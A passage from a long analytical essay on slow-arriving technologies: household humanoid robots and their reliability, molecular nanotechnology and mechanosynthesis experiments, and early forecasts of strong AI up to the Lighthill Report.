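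iRobot had a working product and sold more than 50 million robots. Chinese competitors then offered vacuum cleaners that navigated better and cost less, and Amazon abandoned a plan to buy the company in January 2024 after European regulators objected. iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 and agreed to hand ownership to Picea, its main manufacturer. It failed on price, in a market it had largely created.

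### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He explained that evolution has been refining animals' senses and movements for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People therefore find walking across a cluttered room effortless and algebra hard, although the walking requires much more computation.

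Another explanation is that robots lack training data, because written records capture reasoning but not movement. AI systems that now outperform most people at many kinds of desk work learned from text on the internet, and no comparable archive records physical details such as how hard people grip a wet glass. If housework is hard because it needs enormous computation, companies will have to wait for better methods or machines. If the main obstacle is a lack of data, they can buy it, and several are now spending heavily on that assumption.

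Touch is the hardest part of that record to supply. Driving is a narrower task because a car mostly has to avoid touching anything but the road, whereas almost every chore requires handling objects. People feel an object starting to slip through their fingertips and tighten their grip before they are aware of it. When the Swedish physiologist Roland Johansson numbed a volunteer's fingertips, she took several times as long to light a match, even though she could still see her hands. Robots have no touch sensors that come close to human skin, although their cameras rival human eyes.

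### The reliability sum

A chore consists of many small steps, and one bad step can ruin it. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a chore of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. Suppose unloading a few dishes takes 20 steps and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time. It then completes the chore about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), so a household that asks for ten such chores a day will see nearly two failures a day. At 99.9% per step, the robot completes the chore 98% of the time, and the household sees one failure about every five days. To fail only once a year, the robot would need to get about 99.9986% of its steps right.

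Demonstration videos hide how often a robot fails. A robot that fails half of its attempts has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five takes.

Multiplying the success rates of individual steps gives too pessimistic an estimate for robots that can correct themselves. A robot that makes a mistake in 1% of steps, but notices and fixes nine out of ten of them, performs like one with 99.9% reliability. Some mistakes also matter more than others. A badly folded towel takes a few seconds to refold, while a tap left running can ruin a kitchen floor. A robot might therefore be useful for laundry long before it is reliable enough to use the sink.

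### How robots learn from demonstrations

The Berkeley programmers told the PR2 how to find a corner. Most current developers instead train a neural network on examples. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset steers the robot through a chore while a computer records camera images, joint positions and motor commands many times a second. Engineers then adjust the network, called a vision-language-action model, until, given the images and an instruction such as "fold the towel", it predicts commands close to the ones the person gave. When the robot works alone, it carries out the predicted commands, then uses new images to predict the next ones. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* describes a robot that traces a towel's edge with its thumb and returns extra towels to the pile, although nobody gave it an explicit model of a towel.

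A neural network large enough to understand an instruction is too slow to control a robot's fingers, so Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, splits the work between two networks. Figure's *Helix* describes a large, slow network that interprets the scene and the goal, and a small, fast one that turns its output into movements 200 times a second. A later version added a third network to control the whole body. Engineers trained it in more than 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*. Simulation works well for balance, because the physics of rigid bodies is well understood, but less well for cloth.

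When a robot learns by copying people, a small error puts it in a position that no demonstrator was ever in, where its next prediction is likely to be worse. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps, so the reliability calculation can also be too optimistic. The usual remedy is to collect more examples, including some of people recovering from mistakes.

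Companies are gathering those examples in three main ways. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of its Optimus robots and have them practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). 1X wants its humanoid, NEO, to learn from working in customers' homes. Figure is relying mainly on people, and planned to spend a billion dollars in a year paying them to film themselves doing chores (Koetsier, 2026, *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*). Its dataset, Index, grows by about 35 minutes of human activity every second, as much as 2,100 people would produce by filming around the clock. Filming people is much cheaper than running robots, but video doesn't record how much force they use.

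### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 Figure published results from a test of this approach. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in robots running a new model, Helix 2.5, to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. The robots had practised these three chores elsewhere, but Figure had collected no data in the homes and kept any toys, towels or bedding that appeared in the practice data out of the test.

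The scoring was strict, according to 腾讯科技's report on the test, *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. To pass the tidying trial, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. Partly finished chores earned no credit, and any human intervention for safety counted as a failure. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. A second model with the same design and practice data, but without the initial training on Index, succeeded in 9% of the same trials.

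The comparison is more informative than the success rate alone, because the two models differed only in their training on film of people. But all-or-nothing scoring makes the improvement look larger than scoring each step would. If the tidying trials succeeded at the overall rates, a robot handling 14 toys would need to put away each toy correctly 96% of the time to reach 56%, and 84% of the time to reach 9%. Failures per toy would have fallen by about three-quarters. That is a large gain from one change in training, but 96% is still far below the 99.9% in the reliability calculation.

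Figure also trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data. Over an eightfold range of data, each doubling reduced the error in predicting the robot's next action by a predictable amount. The company takes this as a reason to buy more data and computing power. This only partly supports that plan, because a robot can predict actions slightly better without finishing many more chores.

Figure ran the test itself, and nobody outside the company had tested any of its home demonstrations by December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). Still, its robots worked on three chores in 30 homes, whereas the PR2 had folded towels perfectly at one table in one laboratory. Household robots can now do several tasks in unprepared places, though unreliably, and this is closer to the vision than doing one task reliably in a prepared place.

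### Brooks's argument about hands

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot and former director of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, thinks that training humanoid robots on video of people will not teach them dexterity, the most important part of the job. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he accepted that neural networks have mastered speech, images and text by training on huge datasets. But he argued that engineers in those fields had already spent decades learning how to capture the right signal and prepare it for a computer, and nobody has done this for touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch. A video of someone buttoning a shirt records nothing that these receptors sense, so more video would never supply the missing data.

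Brooks also objected to legs. A walking robot constantly uses energy to keep its balance, and a fall releases that energy. Because weight grows with the cube of height, a robot twice as tall weighs about eight times as much, so harmless falls by a small robot are little evidence that a full-sized one is safe. He advised people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking humanoid. He expects the successful "humanoids" of the 2040s to have wheels and specialised grippers.

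Developers often see a different main difficulty. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), which describes a robot model that can clean unfamiliar kitchens, argues that the biggest challenge is getting a simple task right in a new place, and that agility and dexterity matter less. Companies have also begun to add the sense of touch that Brooks found missing. Figure's newer robots have fingertip sensors and palm cameras, and their control network uses both. NEO's hands can sense touch and control their force, though *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) notes that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. To make NEO safer, 1X replaced stiff metal joints with cables that act as tendons and kept its weight to 30 kilograms, about half that of its competitors.

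Figure's 30-home test is evidence against the strongest version of Brooks's argument, that robots learn almost nothing about handling objects from film of people. It is much weaker evidence about dexterity, because a robot can pick up toys, towels and bedding even if it grips them clumsily or too hard. Handling wet glasses, shirt buttons and jar lids would properly test his claim.

His account of hands also has support from Tesla, which would benefit if he were wrong. Lambert reported that on Tesla's October 2026 earnings call, Elon Musk agreed that the hand was the main hardware problem, because fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects yet survive constant wear, and a robot's skin does not heal. Figure also faces a lawsuit from its former head of product safety, who alleges that it dismissed him after he warned that its robots could fracture a human skull. Figure denies this and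 says it dismissed him for poor performance.

Brooks is probably right that robots will not learn human dexterity from video alone, but he may overestimate how much that matters. A robot with clumsy hands could still do a useful share of the housework. The PR2 could fold a towel with grippers that had only two fingers each.

### What customers can buy

Humanoid robots were selling in late 2026, but mostly for use outside the home. Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, according to Counterpoint Research figures on HumanoidMegaHub, an industry news site. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter.

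*Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that Tesla had just started producing Optimus robots in Fremont and had shipped none to outside customers. In April 2024, Musk said outside sales might begin by the end of 2025. He now puts them around the end of 2027, so the date has slipped two years in the two and a half years since. The first buyers will be companies with dangerous or repetitive industrial work. Musk listed keeping the robot from wearing out after a month among the problems still to solve.

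Figure had sold none to households either. Its clearest outside result came from a BMW plant in South Carolina, where a ten-month pilot in 2025 moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). That is about 72 parts an hour, in a factory that had added barriers and partitions for the robot. Brett Adcock, Figure's founder, said in November 2026 that he hoped a robot could do several hours of chores in any home within six months, but could not promise it. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that robots would reach homes later still, probably on lease, and that well over a thousand of Figure's robots were on the company's own campus.

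1X's NEO is the closest to a household product. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and American deliveries are due to start in 2026. According to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), customers booked the first year's capacity of 10,000 robots within five days of the launch in October 2025. But a booking requires only a refundable $200 deposit, so those customers had committed at most $2 million towards robots worth $200 million. The bookings are therefore better evidence of curiosity than of demand. Tuesday Labs, a New York startup, has since copied 1X's terms for a $20,000 robot that it hopes to deliver in 2028 or later. The robot's design still needs a major overhaul, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

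In early November 2026, probably none, or almost none, of 1X's paying customers had a NEO at home. Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called the robot "upcoming" and noted that the chief executive, Bernt Børnich, had promised to get it into homes that year. Børnich has said that most people wrongly see humanoids as a robotics problem when they are a manufacturing problem. But Oitzman reported in The Robot Report that when 1X opened its factory in Hayward, California, the first robots went to its own researchers and to internal home testing. Testing before a launch is sensible, but it suggests that 1X still had robotics problems to solve.

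1X's NEO robot will be able to open doors, fetch objects and switch on lights by itself when it arrives. For harder chores, the owner books a time in an app, and a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset does the work through the robot. The company calls this Expert Mode and also gets training data from each session. Owners can blur people and put rooms off limits, and a ring on the robot's head lights up while someone is connected. When the Wall Street Journal's Joanna Stern tried NEO before its launch, an operator controlled it as it loaded a dishwasher, wiped a table and folded a sweater, according to *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian magazine Компьютерра. Stern wrote that loading three items took about five minutes. The robot was slow even under human control, so better AI alone may not be enough.

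1X has not shown how many hours of operator help a typical household will need, and its prices depend on that number. If an operator costs $20 an hour, a $499 monthly subscription would pay for about 25 hours a month, or 50 minutes a day, with nothing left for the robot itself. The same $499 would hire a human cleaner at $35 an hour for about 14 hours, and the cleaner would work much faster. 1X could reduce labor costs by hiring operators in countries with lower wages or having each operator supervise several robots. But if most chores still need an operator's full attention, the business will be unprofitable at these prices, even if demand is high.

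## Molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to manufacture things with machines that put molecules exactly where a design requires them. Chemists normally mix enormous numbers of molecules, which collide at random, and steer the result by choosing the ingredients, temperature and catalyst. A molecular machine would instead hold one reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot on the product, where it would bond. This process, called mechanosynthesis, could in principle build a product with every atom in its intended place.

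The physicist Richard Feynman raised the idea in a talk in California in December 1959. He could see no law of physics against arranging atoms one at a time, and he suggested that machines could build smaller machines, which would build smaller ones still. The talk attracted little attention until the 1980s. In a 1981 paper, Drexler proposed building up from molecules instead of shrinking machines. Chemists would design new proteins, the molecules that do most of the mechanical work in living cells, and use them to build more capable machines.

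Drexler's popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "assemblers" that could make almost anything, including copies of themselves. *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on his doctoral thesis, worked through the engineering of bearings, gears, computers and a factory that would fit on a desk. The smallest devices in that factory would join molecules into parts, and larger devices would join those parts into bigger ones, until the product was big enough to pick up.

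### Precision and speed

Heat makes everything jiggle, so a tiny tip might seem too shaky to place a molecule. The size of the jiggle depends on how stiff the tip is. If the tip behaves like a spring of stiffness s, its typical displacement in any one direction is:

x = √(kT / s)

Here T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a tip with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre typically strays by 0.02 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The bond between two carbon atoms in diamond is 0.154 nanometres long, nearly eight times that distance.

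Neighbouring sites on a diamond surface are about 0.25 nanometres apart, so the tip would have to stray by half that distance to end up nearer the wrong one. The chance of that at any given moment is less than one in a billion, but it would be about one in forty with a stiffness of 1 newton per metre. Heat therefore does not rule out mechanosynthesis, but the machines must be stiff, which is one reason Drexler moved from soft proteins to designs made of diamond-like material.

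Speed is a bigger problem. Drexler has argued that one device could carry out about a million reactions a second. A gram of carbon contains 5 × 10²² atoms, so a single tip placing a million atoms a second would take about 1.6 billion years to build a gram. Finishing in an hour would take about 14 trillion tips. Zyvex Labs, a Texan company that took up Drexler's goal, therefore describes trillions of machines, each the size of a bacterium, in its white paper *Molecular Nanotechnology*.

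Nobody could build trillions of machines one by one, so the machines would have to copy themselves. Suppose a machine contains a billion atoms and can copy itself at a million atoms a second. Each copy takes about 17 minutes, and 44 doublings, or roughly twelve hours, turn one machine into more than 14 trillion. On these generous assumptions, almost all the difficulty is in building the first one. People also feared this rapid growth, because a machine that copied itself outside the factory might be hard to stop. Drexler had warned of this danger in 1986, and his later designs used fixed machinery instead of free-roaming replicators.

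### What companies sell as nanotechnology

Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology" for this goal, but most people now use it for any work with structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres across. That definition includes sunscreen particles, stain-resistant trousers and computer chips. IBM (2026) announced a "sub-1 nanometer" chip in June, but the number is the name of a manufacturing generation, not the width of any part of the transistor. Chipmakers deposit and etch material in bulk, without choosing where each atom goes. By 2003 Drexler had started to call his own goal "molecular manufacturing" to avoid the confusion.

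Some marketing still sounds like Drexler. Atomic Machines, an American company, had raised $250 million by October 2026, as Popa reported in *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a 50-microsecond switch* (2026). Its founder, Jeff Holden, described the mission as "on-demand, universal command of matter". But Holden (2026) wrote that the company's first products would be tiny machines with features measured in microns. A micron is about 4,000 silicon atoms wide, so the company could succeed without deliberately placing individual atoms.

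### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Drexler's best-known opponent was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for the discovery of hollow, cage-shaped carbon molecules. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, Smalley pointed out that a chemical reaction involves many atoms around the one the machine is placing, and argued that the machine would need a finger to control each of them. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit into the space where the reaction happens. They would also be sticky, because an atom would often bond to the finger and not come off. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, later quoted Smalley's conclusion that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers".

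Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed that December with three further letters in Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003). Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms need no separate fingers because bonds hold them together. Enzymes and ribosomes, the protein-building machines in cells, already work without fingers.

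Smalley answered that a machine using something like an enzyme would have to work in water, and so could never make silicon, steel or most other materials of modern industry. If it worked without water, he said, Drexler would have to explain a kind of chemistry that nobody knew. Drexler wrote in his second letter that his factories would contain no enzymes. Instead, conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in a vacuum, and most unwanted reactions would not occur because each molecule could touch only its intended partner.

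In the last letter, Smalley compared this to trying to make two people fall in love by pushing them together. He wrote that a robot arm would certainly cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since he had not proposed them and chemistry does not need them. Smalley was also too strict about water. Some enzymes work well outside the normal conditions of life, and the protein complex that makes oxygen in plants does not operate in water. But his complaint about the short list of reactions was sound. Drexler had calculations for a few reactions but no experiment showing that any of them worked as reliably as he needed, and Smalley had none showing that they would fail. Their exchange did not settle which reactions a machine could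 drive by position alone, or how often each would go wrong.

### The 2006 review

A 2003 American law called for an official study of whether "molecular self-assembly" could be used to manufacture materials and devices, according to the text published by the National Academies. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves as they drift and collide, as water molecules do when they form ice. The study committee chose to consider Drexler's larger proposal as well, and reported in the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006).

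The committee found that self-assembly already worked for materials and moderately complex devices. It becomes less useful as products get more complex, because errors accumulate and simple self-assembly cannot correct them. A machine that could build complicated things would need some way to check or sort its parts.

The committee declined to judge whether Drexler's proposal would work. It wrote that his arguments used accepted science but required tools that did not exist, and that calculating that a structure would be stable does not show how to build it. It said the range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency that such factories could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". The committee compared the work to the Russian engineer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets, which was correct, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has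 built. It recommended funding researchers who could run experiments linked to the theory.

This was a fair reading of the evidence in 2006. It supported neither Smalley, who had called the assembler impossible, nor Drexler, who had said his analysis had survived a decade of scrutiny.

### Moving atoms with a probe

The experiments the committee wanted had begun on a small scale in 1989, when Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM used a scanning tunnelling microscope to spell the company's initials with 35 xenon atoms. The microscope holds a sharp metal needle just above a surface and measures the current across the gap. The needle can also drag atoms along the surface. Xenon barely sticks to anything, so the letters lasted only because the surface was close to absolute zero.

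Later experimenters worked with strong chemical bonds. In the 1990s Joseph Lyding's group at the University of Illinois used current from a needle to remove selected hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, which left reactive spots in a chosen pattern. In 2000 Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used a needle to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan pulled single silicon atoms out of a surface by mechanical contact alone, and put atoms back. These were advances, but most relied on electric current to break bonds or produced flat structures. Experimenters also rarely knew which atoms were at the end of the needle, so they could not easily repeat a reaction.

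CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, solved the needle problem by turning the microscope upside down, as Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues described in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025). The moving part is a silicon chip with a clean, flat end. The surface below it is dotted with tall, identical molecules, each of which acts as a needle and images the chip. The molecules are also the tools. Each has a rigid cage, three legs that grip the surface, and a pair of carbon atoms on top, capped with an iodine atom.

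To use a tool, the operator raises the voltage until the iodine comes off, which leaves the carbon pair highly reactive. The operator then lines it up with a target on the chip, sets the voltage to zero, and brings the two together in steps of 0.05 nanometres until a bond forms. Pulling them apart must then break a bond somewhere. In the first tests, the tool picked up a single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials. No current flowed during the reaction, so position and movement alone drove it, as Drexler had proposed.

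Adding atoms took another few months. In May 2026 Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that they had placed carbon pairs at chosen spots on the chip in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. They arranged nine pairs in an X. They also bonded a second pair to one already in place, making a four-carbon chain that nobody had reported before. Building two such chains side by side takes four steps, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%, so the chance of finishing without an error is about 70%.

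The result depends heavily on the tool and the surface. Cowie and colleagues had covered the silicon with hydrogen and exposed only the target. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) report that on bare silicon, the same tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The bond between the carbon pair and the germanium atom in the tool's cage is almost exactly as strong as the new bond between carbon and silicon, so either could break. They replaced the germanium with carbon, which holds the pair more tightly, and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at the relatively mild temperature of −196 °C. They used it to cut an L-shaped pit about ten atoms in size and to correct a mistake by removing a stray atom.

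These experiments partly address Smalley's objection. He expected a robot arm to produce the wrong reaction most of the time. On bare silicon it did so nearly half the time, until a small change to the tool made the reaction dependable. Smalley's list is still very short, but it now has at least three entries: removing hydrogen, removing silicon and adding pairs of carbon atoms. Even 163 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2%. At the 93% success rate for a single carbon pair, a sequence of 100 placements would succeed about once in a thousand tries, unless the operator could repair errors.

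The work is also extremely slow, because the operator makes a new image after every small step. If placing two carbon atoms takes ten minutes, the rate is 300 million times lower than a million atoms a second. Automation should help. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee have developed an AI system that manipulates individual molecules, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). But no amount of automation would let one microscope build anything close to a gram of material. All the mechanosynthesis results above come from one company, which treats the underlying data as its intellectual property.

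### DNA and protein machines

Chemists have built much larger precise structures by self-assembly. In 2006 Paul Rothemund of the California Institute of Technology introduced DNA origami, in which about two hundred short strands of DNA stick to matching places on one long strand and fold it into a planned shape. Billions of copies can form at once in a test tube, so self-assembly avoids the speed problem. *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) describes a review that traces the field's progress from fixed shapes to moving devices for sensing and drug delivery. According to the review, poor stability, safety questions and the difficulty of manufacturing at scale still limit their use.

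Proteins can serve as the moving parts of molecular machines. By 2002 Carlo Montemagno's group had taken a protein that rotates in living cells and added a chemical switch, so that zinc stopped the motor and removing the zinc let it turn again. Such machines are too soft to do the diamond chemistry in *Nanosystems*. In his reply to Smalley, Drexler suggested that chemists could instead use them to gain some control over where reactions happen, then use that control to build stiffer machines. No one has yet completed this second step.

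### Zyvex

Jim Von Ehr, who had made a fortune in desktop-publishing software, founded Zyvex in Texas in 1997. Zyvex Labs' *Zyvex Corporation Timeline* gives the company's purpose as developing and commercialising atomically precise manufacturing, another name for Drexler's goal. Von Ehr paid for much of the work himself. In D Magazine's *The Nano Revolution*, he answered objections like Smalley's by saying that engineers could control a molecule's surroundings so well that it would have to behave as they wanted.

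The plan soon became longer and less direct. By 2004 Zyvex was calling a high-output assembler "a very long-term project" on its website and saying that affordable manufacturing would need massive parallelism. Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), which quotes the website, also reports that in March of that year Von Ehr announced a ten-year plan to build an assembler, admitting that it replaced a more ambitious one. Meanwhile Zyvex had won a federal award to develop machines that would assemble parts thousands of times larger than molecules.

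Zyvex sold useful products that had little to do with assemblers. In 2007 it split into three companies. One, later bought by the large instrument manufacturer Thermo, made probes that chipmakers use to find faults in circuits. Another mixed carbon nanotubes into materials for sports equipment and defence. In his slides for a 2017 talk, *From Lab to Market*, Von Ehr also advertised a patrol boat with a range of 1,200 nautical miles. The ten-year plan had ended in 2014 without producing an assembler.

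The third company, Zyvex Labs, kept the original goal. In 2022 it launched a machine that removes chosen hydrogen atoms from silicon, an automated version of Lyding's method. Zyvex Labs' *The World's 1st Sub-Nanometer Resolution Lithography System* gives its resolution as 0.768 nanometres, the width of two rows of surface atoms. Dallas Innovates' *Zyvex Labs Unveils 'World's Highest-Resolution Lithography System'* (2022) reported that the work had attracted $28 million from agencies such as DARPA, the American military's research agency. The company's chief executive, John Randall, said the machine was for research into quantum computers and similar devices, not for manufacturing. After 25 years, Zyvex could remove atoms in a pattern but still had no machine for building products out of them.

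### CBN Nano and its backers

CBN Nano now has the strongest claim to be pursuing Drexler's goal directly. Two of his long-standing allies, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, have co-written its papers. A sister company that prints banknotes and passports funds the work and wants security features that nobody can forge. In 2019 the federal government contributed C$40 million to the C$220 million project, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019). BetaKit reported that the other C$180 million came from the banknote printer.

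According to the government's announcement, the project would be the first to do atomically precise manufacturing on a commercial scale. Henderson (2019), in *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification*, described it as a five-year plan. Six years later, CBN's scientists were removing single hydrogen atoms. That is a long way from a commercial factory, but it is closer to Drexler's chemistry than Zyvex's products were. A patient owner with a use for the first small products may suit this kind of work better than a ten-year venture fund.

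### Why fusion attracted far more money

The whole CBN project was worth about US$170 million when it began. Fusion companies have raised more than 80 times that amount in six years. In July 2026, one company developing a stellarator, a fusion machine with a twisted ring of magnets, raised at least $300 million, according to AlleyWatch's *The 19 Largest Global Startup Funding Rounds of July 2026* (2026).

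One reason is that molecular nanotechnology has few products to sell during development. A factory that can place only ten atoms makes nothing most customers would want. Zyvex needed income, but each product that earned some took engineers away from the assembler. This cannot be the whole explanation, because fusion companies also have very little to sell before they finish a power plant.

Fusion companies can show investors how close their triple product is to the threshold. Nanotechnologists could report the share of placements that succeed, the number they can make in a row or the atoms placed per second, but they have not agreed on one measure or on the value it must reach. That value depends on the product and on how well the machine corrects mistakes. A machine of a billion atoms with no error correction would need a failure rate of around one in a billion, while one that checked every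 placement could tolerate a far higher rate. An investor therefore cannot tell whether raising the success rate from 54% to 93% is a tenth of the progress needed or a millionth, which makes staged financing difficult.

Dates are just as vague. Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress* says "No one knows" when molecular nanotechnology will arrive. This is more honest than many fusion forecasts, but of little use to a fund manager. The 2006 committee noted that if chipmakers kept halving their smallest features every five years, they would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years. That would let them make atomic patterns on a chip by around 2046, but it would not give them a general factory.

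Drexler's supporters blame politics as well. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which has coordinated American research in the field since 2000, gained support partly through talk of building things atom by atom. A writer in The New Atlantis argued that politicians thought they were investing in Drexler's vision, not in stain-free "nano-pants". Another article in the same journal complained that nearly all the money had gone to more ordinary research. The Nanobot blog post *clash of nanotech titans* (2003) suggested that officials and businesses had embraced Smalley's view because, if assemblers were impossible, nobody had to worry about runaway replicators.

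The money and the name did go to other research, and fear of the replicators probably contributed. But these accounts come from people sympathetic to Drexler, and they understate a simpler cause. Researchers who studied nanotubes or tiny particles could propose an experiment and finish it within a three-year grant. In 2006 the committee found that the case for molecular manufacturing did not yet amount to a research plan, so an agency that wanted to fund it would have struggled to specify what work it was paying for. Some of the ordinary research has since proved useful for the original goal. CBN prepares its silicon with the hydrogen-removal method from Lyding's laboratory, a method that researchers later refined mainly because they wanted to build quantum computers.

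## Strong AI

Nobody could build the machines Drexler designed, but early researchers in artificial intelligence already had the electronic computer, and most of them thought it lacked only the right program. They hoped to make it do the full range of human intellectual work, from drafting a contract to proving a theorem. The human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, is the existence proof for strong AI in this sense.

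### Promises of the 1950s and 1960s

The field took its name from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), in which McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues requested funding to bring ten people together for two months. They wanted to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and they expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems in a single summer. They gave no date for a machine as capable as a person. They wrote that existing computers might be too slow and too small, but that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

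Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. His best-known forecast is that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their sources, dates it to 1960. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. However, Simon was distinguishing what machines could do from what it would be economical to have them do, and his technical claim covered all work. Machines could not do all human work by 1980 or 1985, so the forecast was wrong whichever date is correct.

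In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying so. The article is unreliable, since it also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a Stanford robot as nearly ready to explore the Moon when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Around the same time, Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert wrote in a funding request to the Pentagon's research agency, *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, that the most important problems lay in using many kinds of knowledge in one system. That does not sound as if they expected to finish by 1978. But Minsky had been optimistic in his own writing in 1967, when he predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

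Researchers as a group were more cautious. Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, reported in 1970 on a poll in which most researchers expected human-level AI in 10 to 100 years, according to *Timing Technology*. He also found "fair agreement that the chief obstacles are not hardware limitations", which is more informative than such a wide range of dates. Michie (1973) published a separate poll of 67 computer scientists in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later. More than half therefore expected it by 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, observed that these answers were not especially optimistic, although early AI predictions are known for their optimism.

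### Lighthill and the first collapse

In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI research. The council was worried about costs and strongly indicated what it expected him to find, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and replies from other scientists.

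In his survey, *Part I Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill approved of computers that automated particular industrial tasks and of computer models that helped psychologists study the brain. He objected to the work meant to connect the two, which he called "building robots". It included attempts to write general problem-solving programs, a goal he judged "as remote as ever". Governments had spent enormous sums on machine translation with very little result. Speech recognition worked only for tiny vocabularies, and handwriting recognition looked "completely out of reach". The programs that did work, such as one that identified chemicals from laboratory measurements, relied on detailed human knowledge of a single subject.

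Lighthill's main explanation was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as its problem gets bigger. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so looking d moves ahead means examining about 35ᵈ positions. Because 35⁴ is about 1.5 million, a computer a million times faster can look not quite four moves further ahead. If the combinatorial explosion were the only factor, better hardware would hardly help.

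Lighthill offered chess as a test case, but his argument proved too pessimistic there. Programmers already knew how to skip lines of play that could not affect the choice of move. At best, this reduces the number of positions to examine to about its square root, so a millionfold increase in speed lets a program look nearly eight moves further ahead. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined some 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion.

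The British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities, according to one history that Muehlhauser cites. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie (1990) described the result as a "shotgun divorce" between two wings of the field and recalled the "AI winter" that followed in Britain. Lighthill often gets the blame for the wider slowdown, as Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) notes, but American agencies had begun cutting earlier, when they cancelled their funding for machine translation after a critical review in 1966. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, however, described 1975 to 1985 as boom years, because practical applications kept total funding up.

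In 1972, scientists wrote to Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s. He favoured the view that general learning systems were unrealistic before 2000, and none had appeared by then. But he was wrong to treat the failures of existing methods as a guide to what any method could do. By the late 1990s, banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques.

### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

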